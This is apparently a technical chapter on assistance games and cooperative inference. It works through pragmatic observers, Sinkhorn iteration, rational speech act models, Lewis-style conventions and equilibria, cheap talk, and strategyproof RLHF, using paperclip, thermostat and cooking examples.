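$$P(\text{fine} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + 1 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13.$$

If grass is fine for a person who is teaching, she can raise the observer's belief that it is fine to 1 by taking the grass, or let it fall to 1/3 by taking the pavement. The two routes are otherwise equally good for her, so she always takes the grass. A pragmatic observer knows this, so if she takes the pavement, the observer concludes that grass is off limits.

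| | Chance of pavement if grass is fine | Chance of pavement if grass is off limits | Belief that grass is fine, after pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Literal person, literal observer** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **Teaching person, pragmatic observer** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An observer can learn from what a teacher doesn't do. When the person stays off the grass, the literal observer learns a little, but the pragmatic observer learns much more, because a teacher for whom grass was fine would have walked on it to show that. If $g$ is the probability that a person for whom grass is fine would take the grass, seeing her on the pavement multiplies the odds that grass is fine by $1-g$. The value of $g$ is one half for the literal person and 1 for the teaching person. When $g = 1$, the prior no longer matters. A pragmatic observer that was 90 per cent sure that grass was fine would drop to zero after seeing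 a single walk on the pavement, whereas a literal observer with the same prior would drop only to 82 per cent.

An omission is informative only if the person had the opportunity to act. If there is no grass near her route, she takes the pavement whatever her preferences, so $g$ is zero and the observer's belief should not change.

The same reasoning can keep a cooperative task from failing. In the cooking example from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), a person wants soup, but her robot starts out believing that she wants salad. Both dishes contain tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad contains spinach. In the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe does not work out that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot sees the same actions but reasons that a person who wanted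 salad, and knew that the robot was unsure, would have added the spinach. It concludes that she wants soup and finishes the dish.

### Repeating the reasoning

The person in the table always picks the surface that convinces the observer most, which corresponds to a very large $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ she chooses each surface in proportion to the belief it produces, and the observer's conclusion is softer. The literal observer's belief that grass is fine is 1 after grass and 1/3 after pavement, so a person for whom grass is fine takes the pavement with probability $\tfrac13 / (1 + \tfrac13) = \tfrac14$. An observer who expects this lowers its belief after pavement to $\tfrac14 / (1 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac15$. The person can then adjust to that observer, the observer to that person, and so on:

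| Round | Chance of pavement if grass is fine | Belief that grass is fine, after pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (literal person and observer) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| 50 | 1/100 | 1/101 |

These figures are calculated from Milli and Dragan's example. If the belief is $1/n$, the person's chance of taking the pavement is $1/(n+1)$, and the observer's next belief is $1/(n+2)$. Under the soft rule, the belief therefore falls slowly towards zero without reaching it, whereas the most convincing choice took it to zero in one step.

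Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, study this iteration in general. They define cooperative inference by two equations that have to hold at the same time:

$$P_L(h \mid d) = \frac{P_T(d \mid h)\,P_{L_0}(h)}{P_L(d)}, \qquad P_T(d \mid h) = \frac{P_L(h \mid d)\,P_{T_0}(d)}{P_T(h)}.$$

$P_L$ is the learner's belief and $P_T$ is the teacher's choice. $P_{L_0}$ is the learner's prior over hypotheses, $P_{T_0}$ is the teacher's prior over data, and the denominators make the probabilities add up to 1. With uniform priors, the calculation needs only a table with a row for each possible datum and a column for each hypothesis. The learner divides every row by its sum, the teacher divides every column by its sum, and they repeat. This procedure is called Sinkhorn iteration.

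Yang and colleagues apply it to a table with the same structure as the grass example. They start half a step earlier, with a learner who only checks which hypotheses are consistent with the data, so the beliefs in their version run 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, also approaching zero. They measure how well a teacher and a learner communicate by the average probability that the learner assigns to the true hypothesis. In the grass example as Milli and Dragan set it up, this average is 2/3 in the first round, 4/5 in the second and 6/7 in the third, and it approaches 1.

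The iteration does not always lead to certainty. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a square table, communication becomes perfect exactly when there is only one way to pair every hypothesis with its own datum without using a zero entry. The grass example meets this condition because "off limits" can only go with the pavement, which leaves the grass for "fine".

Now suppose people stray onto forbidden grass one time in ten. The other pairing becomes possible too, and the observer's belief after seeing someone take the pavement falls with each round of reasoning, from 0.36 to 0.27 to 0.26, and settles at 0.25. More rounds cannot remove the remaining doubt, because either kind of person could still walk on the grass.

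Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, prove that the iteration converges for every table without an empty row or column, whether or not it has as many data as hypotheses. They also prove that a small change in a square table produces only a small change in the limit. Convergence is slower when some entries have to shrink to zero. In the grass example, for example, the belief comes within 0.01 of its limit after three rounds if people sometimes stray, but takes 50 rounds if they never do.

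All these results concern a single choice of data. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends the method to a teacher who presents data one at a time. Before each new datum, both parties recalculate the shared table from the learner's current beliefs, and the teacher chooses from the new table.

### Why the most convincing choice can fail

Many models stop after one or two rounds, and some have the teacher simply pick the most convincing datum for each hypothesis. A learner who ignores how the teacher chooses can remain unsure unnecessarily. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a learner has to find a threshold that is 1, 2 or 3. The teacher can show that 0 lies below the threshold and that one other number, 1, 2 or 3, does not. If the threshold is 3, her best choice is to show 0 and 3, which fit all three thresholds. A learner who ignores her reasons gives the true threshold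 a probability of 1, 1/2 or 1/3 when it is 1, 2 or 3 respectively, or 0.61 on average. A learner who considers her reasons can infer from 0 and 3 that the threshold is 3, because she would have shown more convincing examples if it were 1 or 2.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that the teacher's method can also be at fault. If she picks the most convincing datum for each hypothesis separately, she may pick the same datum for several hypotheses. Then even a learner who understands her method cannot tell those hypotheses apart.

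For an invented example, imagine a cook who learns from a diner's order how much spice to use in future. A diner who cannot stand spice always orders mild. One who likes a little orders mild four times in five and medium otherwise. One who loves spice orders medium or hot equally often. With a uniform prior, a literal cook's beliefs are:

| Order | Cannot stand spice | Likes a little | Loves spice |
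|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | **5/9** | **4/9** | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 2/7 | 5/7 |
| Hot | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The bold figure in each column marks the most convincing order for that diner. The diner who likes a little spice should order mild, since 4/9 is more than 2/7, but so should the diner who cannot stand spice. Nobody orders medium, although the cook could have learned exactly what it needs to know from that order. The full iteration avoids this waste. Once the cook expects the diners to choose in proportion to its beliefs, medium becomes a better sign of "likes a little" (0.48) than mild (0.38). Since this table allows only one complete pairing of orders with diners, further rounds make each order stand for one diner.

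Wang and colleagues' criticism matters less when the parties care about reward. In the paperclip game, the person had only three choices but $\theta$ could take infinitely many values, so she could not distinguish them all. She did not need to, because the observer would make the same batch for most neighbouring values. Failing to distinguish two values lowers the reward only when the observer would act differently on them.

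### A parallel in language

People make similar inferences when they listen to one another. "Some of the apples are red" is literally true even if all of them are, but a listener usually takes it to mean that not all are. The listener assumes that a speaker who knew they were all red would have said so, because that would have been more informative.

Linguists and psychologists use the rational speech act model for this kind of reasoning. It usually has three layers (*Practical introduction to RSA*, 2021): a literal listener takes words at face value, a speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener interprets words as that speaker's choices. These layers correspond to the literal observer, the person teaching and the pragmatic observer.

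The word "some" in the apple example corresponds exactly to the pavement. Suppose there are three apples and the speaker can say that none, some or all are red. With equal prior probabilities, a literal listener who hears "some" gives one, two and three red apples a probability of 1/3 each. Suppose the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability the literal listener would then give to the true number of red apples. If all three are red, she says "all" with probability 3/4 and "some" with probability 1/4. If one or two are red, she always says "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives three red apples a probability of 1/9 instead of 1/3.

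Wang and colleagues compared a one-round model and the full iteration with bets that people placed in Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller's earlier experiment with three apples. Both models reproduced the inference from "some" to "not all". Their predictions differ for sentences such as "two of the apples are red" if "two" literally means "at least two". In the full iteration, the listener takes every number word to mean the exact number, while in the one-round model the listener gives the truth an average probability of only one half. Wang and colleagues found the full iteration closer to what people do. This would be weaker evidence for the full iteration if "two" means "exactly two", because the listener would then have nothing to infer.

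Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, tested the one-round reasoning with sets of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has one word to pick out an object. In their model, she chooses each true word with probability inversely proportional to the number of objects it fits. For the blue circle, she says "circle" two times in three, because "circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two. For the blue square, she says "blue" and "square" equally often, because each fits two objects. A listener who initially considers the three objects equally likely and hears "blue" should then assign 60 per cent probability to the blue square and 40 per cent to the blue circle.

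Frank and Goodman asked one group of people to bet on which word a speaker would use, and another to bet on which object she meant. A third group bet on the object without understanding the word, which measured how much each object stood out by itself. The model used this third group's bets as the listener's prior, and its predictions correlated with the listeners' bets at 0.99. Part of that agreement is easy, since no listener thinks that "blue" refers to a green object. When Frank and Goodman removed all predictions of 0 and 100 per cent, the correlation was lower but still high, at 0.87.

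### Reward, information, or both

Unlike most actions, words take the speaker almost no effort and benefit her only through their effect on the listener. The person in the paperclip game had to make something, and what she made had a value of its own. An observer therefore needs to know what she was trying to get from her choice, and the models above differ on this.

A literal person chooses only for direct reward, as when she takes coffee because she wants to drink it. A teacher in the model of Shafto and colleagues chooses only to inform, and so does a person who follows the showing formula. People make such choices when they point at a jar or tell somebody which word is right. Milli and Dragan describe a version of the assistance game that rewards both parties for the accuracy of the observer's estimate, not for what the observer then does. In that version, a person should accept any loss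 to herself if it makes her clearer.

Many choices carry reward and information at once. In their experiments, Milli and Dragan use a model in which the person's reward at each step is

$$r' = r + \kappa\,(b_{t+1} - b_t),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward of the step, $b_t$ is the literal observer's belief in the true reward function at time $t$, and $\kappa$ sets how much the person cares about teaching. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the belief terms add up to $\kappa$ times the difference between the final and the initial belief. A loop then pays only if it leaves the observer better informed at the end.

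When teaching lowers the teacher's own reward, her not taking an action is evidence only if taking it would have been worthwhile for her. Suppose, in the grass example, that the grass is wet and crossing it lowers the person's own reward by 1 even when grass is fine. A literal person with $\beta = 1$ then crosses it with probability 0.27 if it is fine and, as before, never if it is off limits. The literal observer's belief that grass is fine is 0.42 after pavement and 1 after grass. A teaching person who maximises her total exactly will therefore cross only if $0.58\,\kappa$ is more than 1, which requires $\kappa$ above about 1.7. If she cares less than this, she takes the pavement whether or not grass is fine, so a pragmatic observer who knows her $\kappa$ learns nothing from her choice.

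In this model, the researcher has to choose $\kappa$, but Fisac and colleagues' model doesn't use it. Their person is noisily rational about the total reward that she and the robot can expect together, given the robot's current belief, so she teaches only as a means to reward, like the person in the paperclip game. Waiting instead of adding spinach is valuable to her because the robot will then help make soup. That value depends on how the robot interprets her waiting, which depends in turn on when she would choose to wait.

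## Why behaviour and interpretation must be solved together

In Fisac and colleagues' cooking example, the person's act depends on how it will be interpreted, and the interpretation depends in turn on the act. The same is true of every assistance game in which the person adapts to the observer, so neither party's strategy can be worked out before the other's.

### What each party needs to know about the other

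A strategy lists an act for every possible $\theta$, although the person has only one $\theta$. The observer needs the whole list to interpret her act. In the paperclip game, the observer can infer from two paperclips that $\theta$ is above one half only if people with lower values make something else. The person needs the list too, because her act distinguishes her only from people who would have chosen differently.

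Take a game with one act by the person and one reply by the observer. Write $\sigma(\theta)$ for the act that the person's strategy prescribes and $\rho(a)$ for the observer's reply to act $a$. Let $u(a;\theta)$ be the value of the act itself and $U(b;\theta)$ the value of reply $b$. The two strategies fit together when

$$\begin{aligned}
\sigma(\theta) &\in \arg\max_{a}\;\big[\,u(a;\theta) + U(\rho(a);\theta)\,\big] && \text{for every } \theta,\\
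\rho(a) &\in \arg\max_{b}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(b;\theta)\;\big|\;\sigma(\theta)=a\,\big] && \text{for every } a \text{ that somebody would choose.}
\end{aligned}$$

The person's condition contains $\rho$ and the observer's contains $\sigma$. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the same conditions for games in which an informed sender signals to a receiver, but they split the observer's condition in two. The receiver's actions must be best given its beliefs, and its beliefs must follow Bayes' rule where possible. Bayes' rule can't be applied after an act that nobody would choose.

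### Why a fixed model stops being true

A designer might try to avoid the circle by studying how people behave and giving the observer an accurate model of that behaviour. Suppose, for example, that a thermostat has to learn what temperature a tenant likes. Her ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between 16 and 26 degrees. On the first evening the room is at 24 degrees, and the thermostat detects only whether she puts on a jumper. It then fixes the temperature for the winter. Her discomfort grows with the square of the difference between the room's temperature and her ideal, so the best setting is the mean of the ideals that fit what she did.

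Tenants who know nothing about the thermostat put on a jumper if they like more than 24 degrees. The designer measures this threshold correctly, and the thermostat is therefore set to 20 degrees if it detects no jumper and 25 if it detects one. A tenant who learns this rule will choose whichever setting is closer to her ideal, since one evening in a jumper matters little compared with a whole winter at the wrong temperature. She now puts on a jumper if she likes more than 22.5 degrees, so the designer's model, which was accurate before the thermostat used it, no longer predicts her behaviour.

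The designer can measure again and update the thermostat, but the tenants will adapt again:

| Tenants wear a jumper above, according to the model | Setting after no jumper | Setting after a jumper | Tenants who know these settings wear one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 22.5 | 19.25 | 24.25 | 21.75 |
| 21.75 | 18.88 | 23.88 | 21.38 |
| 21 | 18.5 | 23.5 | 21 |

Only the model in the last row still describes the tenants correctly after they adapt to it. It also serves them better, with an average squared distance from the tenant's ideal of 2.08, compared with 4.33 when tenants ignore the thermostat and its model correctly assumes that they do.

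In general, a model $\sigma$ of the person survives its own use only if it meets the condition that expert behaviour failed to meet in the paperclip game,

$$\sigma = \mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\sigma)),$$

and then $\sigma$ and $\mathrm{br}(\sigma)$ are best responses to each other. Nash equilibrium enters the analysis here as a test of consistency. Any other model describes people who have not noticed how the observer works, or have noticed and don't mind.

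A model that fails the test reduces reward only where it changes the observer's reply. Suppose the observer in the paperclip game believes that the person divides the values of $\theta$ into equal thirds, and so expects to see one of each a third of the time. A person who best responds to this observer makes one of each only 11 per cent of the time. The model is badly wrong, but the observer still makes the right batch after every act, so it loses no reward.

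People sometimes adapt in this way. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that some users of recommender systems avoid clicking on things because a click would bring more of the same. He added that he gives robots better information because he knows how they are likely to misinterpret it. Both examples are anecdotes, and the second involves an unusually expert user.

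### The best pair is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not be the best pair

In a common-payoff game there is a single number to maximise. Let $V(\sigma,\rho)$ be the payoff that both parties expect before the person learns $\theta$, and let $(\sigma^*,\rho^*)$ be a pair that makes it as large as possible. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
V(\sigma,\rho^*) &\le V(\sigma^*,\rho^*) \quad \text{for every } \sigma,\\
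V(\sigma^*,\rho) &\le V(\sigma^*,\rho^*) \quad \text{for every } \rho,
\end{aligned}$$

because no pair at all does better. These two lines are the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), makes the same observation about any game: a combination that is best for everyone must be an equilibrium.

The argument doesn't run backwards. An equilibrium has to beat only the pairs that differ from it in one party's strategy, and a better pair may differ in both. In the paperclip game this happens because the observer could attach its three batches to the person's three acts in any order. There are six one-to-one pairings, and all six are equilibria. (This and the other calculations on the paperclip game below are arithmetic on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' payoffs, not results from their paper.)

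| After two paperclips, the observer makes | After one of each | After two staples | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples | 69.27 |
| 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 50 of each | 69.03 |
| 50 of each | 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 69.03 |
| 90 staples | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 68.53 |
| 50 of each | 90 staples | 90 paperclips | 68.53 |
| 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips | 68.28 |

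The top row is the natural convention, with the thresholds of 41/92 and 51/92 from the original analysis. The bottom row is its complete reversal, in which a person asks for staples by making paperclips. To check the reversal, write out her three totals:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{two paperclips:}\quad & 2\theta + 90(1-\theta) = 90 - 88\theta,\\
\text{one of each:}\quad & 51,\\
\text{two staples:}\quad & 2(1-\theta) + 90\theta = 2 + 88\theta.
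\end{aligned}$$

She makes two paperclips if $\theta$ is below 39/88, two staples if it is above 49/88, and one of each in between. An observer that sees two staples therefore infers a mean of about 0.78 for $\theta$, so its best batch is 90 paperclips. If it sees two paperclips, it infers a mean of about 0.22, so its best batch is 90 staples. Neither party gains by changing strategy alone, so the reversed convention is as stable as the natural one.

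The other four pass for the same reason. Her own two items are worth so little compared with the observer's batch that she picks the act that brings the batch she wants, except very near the thresholds. In all six conventions, the lower threshold is between 0.44 and 0.45 and the upper one is between 0.55 and 0.56. The averages differ by less than 1 because the order affects little more than the value of those two items. If the items were worth nothing, all six conventions would have the same average.

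The natural convention is the best pair available on average over $\theta$. An observer that never uses one of its three batches can earn at most 67.5 on average, and the person's items add at most 1.5, so a pair with such an observer cannot exceed 69. But the natural convention is not best at every $\theta$. At $\theta = 0.49$ it gives the person 51, while the pair in the second row would give her 51.02, because there she asks for the mixed batch by making two staples, which she slightly prefers to one of each.

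The reversed convention earns 68.28, less than the 69 that the pair earns when the person acts as an expert and the observer expects her to. Two parties who anticipate each other perfectly can thus end up worse off than two who never considered the matter. That loss is small. The danger lies in a mismatch. If the person follows the natural convention while the observer follows the reversed one, the average total is

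$$2\int_{51/92}^{1} (90 - 88\theta)\,d\theta + 51\cdot\frac{10}{92} \approx 24.8.$$

An observer that ignored her and always made the mixed batch would bring the total to about 51.5. At $\theta = 1$, where she wants only paperclips, the mismatched observer makes 90 staples and she gets 2 instead of 92.

Hadfield-Menell described this risk to Filan for codes in general. A person who could encode her preferences in arbitrary symbols could convey almost unlimited detail. But if the observer decoded them with a different scheme, there would be no limit to how badly it could do, and with some schemes, a small change would make it minimise what she wants. Imitation, he said, conveys less but relies only on people doing roughly what they want, so the more harmful a mistake is, the less often they tend to make it.

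### Acts that nobody uses

Expert behaviour can itself be part of an equilibrium in the paperclip game, which seems to contradict Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem. Suppose the observer still makes 90 paperclips after two paperclips and 90 staples after two staples, but interprets one of each as a wish for staples and makes 90 of them. The person then gets $1 + 90(1-\theta) = 91 - 90\theta$ from making one of each. That is less than $92(1-\theta)$ when $\theta$ is below one half and less than $92\theta$ when it is above. She never gains by making one of each, so she acts as an expert and the pair earns 69 on average. The observer's odd interpretation doesn't lower this average because an expert makes one of each only at $\theta = 1/2$, which has probability zero.

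In the theorem, the observer replies to one of each with the mixed batch. Both replies are technically best responses to an expert, because they differ only after an act the observer never expects.

There are good reasons to prefer the theorem's version. If the observer expects a noisily rational person instead of a perfect expert, the mixed batch is its only best reply to one of each. Game theorists also interpret an unexpected act by asking who could gain from it. A person gains from making one of each, rather than acting as an expert, only if $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 and the observer replies with the mixed batch. An observer that believes $\theta$ is in that range will make the mixed batch, and expert behaviour is then no longer a best response.

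The observer's responses to acts the person never takes can support much worse equilibria. Suppose the observer makes 50 of each item if the person makes one of each, and otherwise tosses a coin between 90 paperclips and 90 staples. The coin toss is worth 45 on average, whatever her preferences. She gets 51 by making one of each and at most 47 otherwise, so she always makes one of each. The observer then learns nothing, and because the mean of $\theta$ is still one half, its best reply is to make 50 of each. Neither party can gain by changing strategy alone, yet they earn 51 when they could earn 69.27. This equilibrium is easy to dismiss, because no belief about $\theta$ would justify the coin toss if she did make two paperclips.

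The same tests don't rule out the reversed convention. People use all three acts under it, so Bayes' rule gives a belief after each one, and every reply is the best one for that belief. The parties need something besides rationality to avoid this convention.

### How two parties come to share a convention

Lewis calls a situation a coordination problem if the parties' interests largely coincide and there are at least two equilibria in which each party strictly prefers its own part, given what the others do. His examples include two people who want to meet, drivers who must all keep to the same side of the road, and two callers whose telephone call is cut off. The callers reconnect only if one rings back and the other waits. When Lewis lived in Oberlin, Ohio, the exchange cut off all local calls after three minutes, and residents settled on the rule that the original caller rang back, though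 the reverse rule would have worked almost as well.

Lewis's first rough definition of a convention is a regularity in behaviour in a recurring coordination problem, where everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. Either the natural or the reversed reading of two paperclips would qualify if enough people used it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates the game that Lewis used for language, in which a sender observes the state of the world and a receiver must match its action to it. An assistance game with one act and one reply has this form, with $\theta$ as the state, except that the person's signals also have value in themselves.

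Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their solution, too, need not be unique. For example, a person can press a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. If she expects the robot to fetch the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue when she wants red, and the robot should then fetch red. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people would settle on matching colours as a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that stands out, and that robots will probably have to account for this tendency.

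Lewis reports that when Schelling gave people new coordination problems and didn't let them communicate, they often did much better than chance. They aimed for the salient equilibrium, meaning the one that was unique in some way they expected each other to notice. It doesn't have to be uniquely good and might even be uniquely bad, so salience helps people reach the same equilibrium but not necessarily the best one. If hunters always split up to catch rabbits, Lewis counts that as a convention, even though they would eat better if they all hunted stag together.

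Precedent is a common source of salience, but people can read the same precedent in more than one way. Suppose you rang a friend yesterday, the line went dead, and you rang back. If your friend rings you today and the line goes dead, you could follow yesterday's example by ringing back or by leaving it to the original caller. An observer has the same difficulty with a new task. If a person's two paperclips once led to 90, the lesson might be "make more of what she makes" or "make 90 of the cheaper item". Lewis points out that several precedents are better than one because differences between the cases tend to rule out false analogies.

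Literal behaviour is a natural starting point for an assistance game. A person who has never thought about the observer makes two paperclips because she likes paperclips, and an observer that assumes this will make more of them. Once she starts to teach, she adjusts the thresholds but keeps the meanings, and the pair arrives at the natural convention. They would reach the reversed convention only if one of them began by expecting it. In the paperclip game, the natural convention also yields slightly more reward, because asking for paperclips by making them gives her the items she prefers. The coloured buttons lack this reward advantage, and two buttons marked A and B would also have no literal meaning to start from.

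A person who is unsure which convention the observer follows may stop revealing her preferences. Let $p$ be the probability she gives to the natural convention, with the reversed one as the only alternative. If she makes one of each item, she gets a mixed batch and a total of 51 under either convention. At $\theta = 1$, making two paperclips yields 92 under the natural convention and 2 under the reversed one, so it is the better choice only if $p$ is above 0.54. This threshold rises to 0.63 at $\theta = 0.7$ and 0.77 at $\theta = 0.6$. If $p$ is below the threshold but not low enough to make two staples the better choice, she makes one of each and hides a preference she would gladly have shown.

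A manufacturer could establish an agreement by telling users how the robot will interpret them. Lewis regards agreement as an especially good way to produce matching expectations, because each party sees the other commit and sees that the other has seen it. This works well for two buttons, but a rich code of preferences requires the user and the designer to communicate about the code first. As Hadfield-Menell remarked to Filan, the problem of specifying preferences then becomes one of specifying how to specify them.

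Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left these questions open in 2016. They note that several optimal pairs may exist and defer the resulting coordination problem to future work. The pair they compute is the best the two parties could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned $\theta$. Using it directly would require somebody to program both parties. They concede that this may not be feasible, although the result might help train people to teach better. They propose to study instead how two independent parties arrive at an equilibrium.

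### A few steps of reasoning instead of an equilibrium

Fisac and colleagues describe why reasoning directly through this circular dependence never ends. The robot needs a belief about the person's preferences, she needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about that, and so on. An equilibrium avoids this regress because each party only needs to be right about the other's strategy. For example, a driver who keeps to the right only needs to expect other drivers to do the same, without considering what they expect of her.

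Another way to avoid an endless chain of reasoning is to stop after a few steps, as the models of a literal observer, a teaching person and a pragmatic observer do. Each party reasons one step further than the party it imagines, and the chain ends wherever the parties stop reasoning about each other. Lewis describes how one person can reproduce another's reasoning, including the other's attempt to reproduce hers. But he doubts that people often hold expectations above about the fourth order ("I expect you to expect me to expect you to …"), which gives some support for a short chain.

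The equilibrium account requires a person to expect the right strategy from the observer, which is a lot to ask of somebody new to the robot. It becomes more reasonable with experience, because she can notice what the robot does after each of her acts without any theory of its beliefs. The account based on a few steps of reasoning requires no experience, but she has to simulate the observer, and the observer has to know how many steps she takes. In the thermostat example, a tenant who responds to the literal thermostat changes her behaviour at 22.5 degrees, one who thinks a round further changes at 21.75, and tenants in equilibrium change at 21. The model gives no reason to expect all tenants to stop reasoning after the same number of steps.

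Step-by-step reasoning selects a single answer where equilibrium analysis leaves six, but that answer depends on the starting point. If the imagined literal person asked for paperclips by making staples, every later step would preserve the reversal. Lewis makes the general point with two people trying to meet. If one expects the other to expect her at a certain place, she can conclude that she should go there, but the same reasoning would have led her to any other place if she had started with a different expectation. Reasoning about each other carries an expectation from one level to the next but cannot supply the first one. Lewis also observes that a situation that justifies a high-order expectation usually justifies a simple one directly. If two friends agreed yesterday to meet at the clock, each can expect the other there without working through four levels.

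The stepwise and equilibrium accounts make the same prediction in the paperclip game, because a person who best responds to a literal observer has already reached the natural equilibrium. When their predictions differ, as with the thermostat, the stepwise account seems to describe new users better, while the equilibrium account seems to better describe experienced users who have seen how the observer responds.

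Hadfield-Menell told Filan that equilibrium analysis should be used "carefully" in assistance games. He sees its main value in finding limits. If even the best pair of strategies leaves the observer ignorant of something that matters, better teaching or interpreting won't help, and the parties need more interaction or richer acts before the observer goes to work. This use of the analysis doesn't require real people to reach equilibrium.

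### What the shared payoff contributes

So far the person has wanted to be understood, but economists usually study signalling between parties whose interests differ. Behaviour and interpretation depend on each other there too, but the sender holds information back. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse an informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. They find that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. Under further assumptions, the best of these equilibria tells the receiver more when the two parties' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, correct errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

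The thermostat shows how the loss arises. Suppose it now serves a landlord who pays for the heating and wants the room $d$ degrees cooler than the tenant does. If tenants wear a jumper above $t$ degrees, the landlord's best settings are $(16+t)/2 - d$ without a jumper and $(t+26)/2 - d$ with one. A tenant whose ideal is exactly $t$ must find the two settings equally good, so $t$ lies halfway between them, and

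$$t = 21 - 2d.$$

When $d = 0$, half the tenants wear a jumper, as before. When $d = 1$, every tenant who likes more than 19 degrees wears one, and the landlord learns less from seeing it. When $d = 2.5$, the threshold falls to 16, so every tenant wears a jumper and the landlord learns nothing from it.

Letting the tenant speak would not restore the lost information. With $d = 0$, she could name her ideal temperature and the landlord could believe her. With $d = 1$, tenants who want more heat than they will get have a reason to exaggerate, and no equilibrium has more than two distinguishable messages, whatever words they use. With $d = 0.5$, the maximum is three. The Columbia slides give the general result that every such game has a largest number of intervals.

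MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) describe two extremes for messages that don't directly affect payoffs. If the parties have common interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one party's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives them the same payoffs as one in which the messages are meaningless. Full understanding is therefore possible when the parties share a payoff and have enough distinct acts, but they still have to find the equilibrium in which it happens.

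When an observer learns from several people at once, interests can diverge again, even if the observer is designed only to serve them. Suppose three tenants who like 18, 20 and 25 degrees share the room, and the thermostat averages the temperatures they request, which must lie between 16 and 26. Honest requests would give 21 degrees. But the tenant who likes 25 does better to request 26, and the one who likes 18 does better to request 16. The tenant who likes 20 can then get exactly that by requesting 18. These requests form an equilibrium in which no tenant reports their true preference.

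Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem for a common way of training language models, where people compare pairs of outputs and an algorithm learns a reward function from their choices. They call a method strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Two recent methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. The paper gives an example in which a single strategic participant makes the outcome of one of these methods almost arbitrarily bad. That participant disagrees strongly with the rest and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

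Strategyproof methods can also produce poor outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method with $k$ participants can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average welfare. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter works badly when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and choosing between two options works badly when neither is good.

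The proposed method estimates each participant's reward weights separately and takes the median of each weight, with a cautious allowance for error. The median of the three tenants' requests would be 20 degrees, and no tenant could move it closer to her own ideal by lying. With many weights, the argument needs an extra assumption, roughly that the program can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. The method is then approximately strategyproof, and its result approaches the best one as the number of participants and the data from each increase.

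A misreporting participant and a teaching person both depart from literal behaviour because they foresee how the observer will respond. To an observer, the tenant who requests 26 degrees when she likes 25 looks much like a person with $\theta = 0.49$ who makes one of each when she slightly prefers two staples. The observer can treat the departure as help only if it knows that it and the person want the same thing.

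## How the joint solution is computed

One can find the best pair of strategies for the paperclip game by hand, because each party acts once and has three choices. Longer tasks have far too many pairs of strategies to list. Most methods for these tasks rely on the fact that, in every assistance game, the person's only private information is $\theta$, which never changes during the game.

### The full definition

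Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game by the list

$$M = \langle S,\ \{A^H, A^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of possible world states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions available to the person and the observer. $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. $\Theta$ is the set of possible values of the reward parameter $\theta$, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward that both parties receive. Both parties know $P_0$, the prior over the first state and $\theta$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

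The game begins with a first state and a $\theta$ drawn from $P_0$, and only the person sees $\theta$. At every step, both parties see the state, act simultaneously, receive the same reward and see what the other did. In some later papers, one party sees the other's action before acting, which changes the formulas slightly. In the paperclip game, the state records how many of each item exist and whose turn it is, and $T$ adds new items to the stock.

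Each party's strategy may depend on everything that party has seen so far. The joint solution is the pair of strategies with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$. In general, problems in which parties with different information pursue a shared reward are among the hardest in planning, and algorithms that handle all of them need time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

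### A coordinator who does not know θ

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by turning the two-party problem into a problem for one decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees what both parties see (the states and all past acts) but not $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator tells the observer what to do and gives the person a rule that assigns an act to each value of $\theta$. The person takes the act assigned to her own value. The coordinator sees this act and rules out every value to which the rule assigns a different one.

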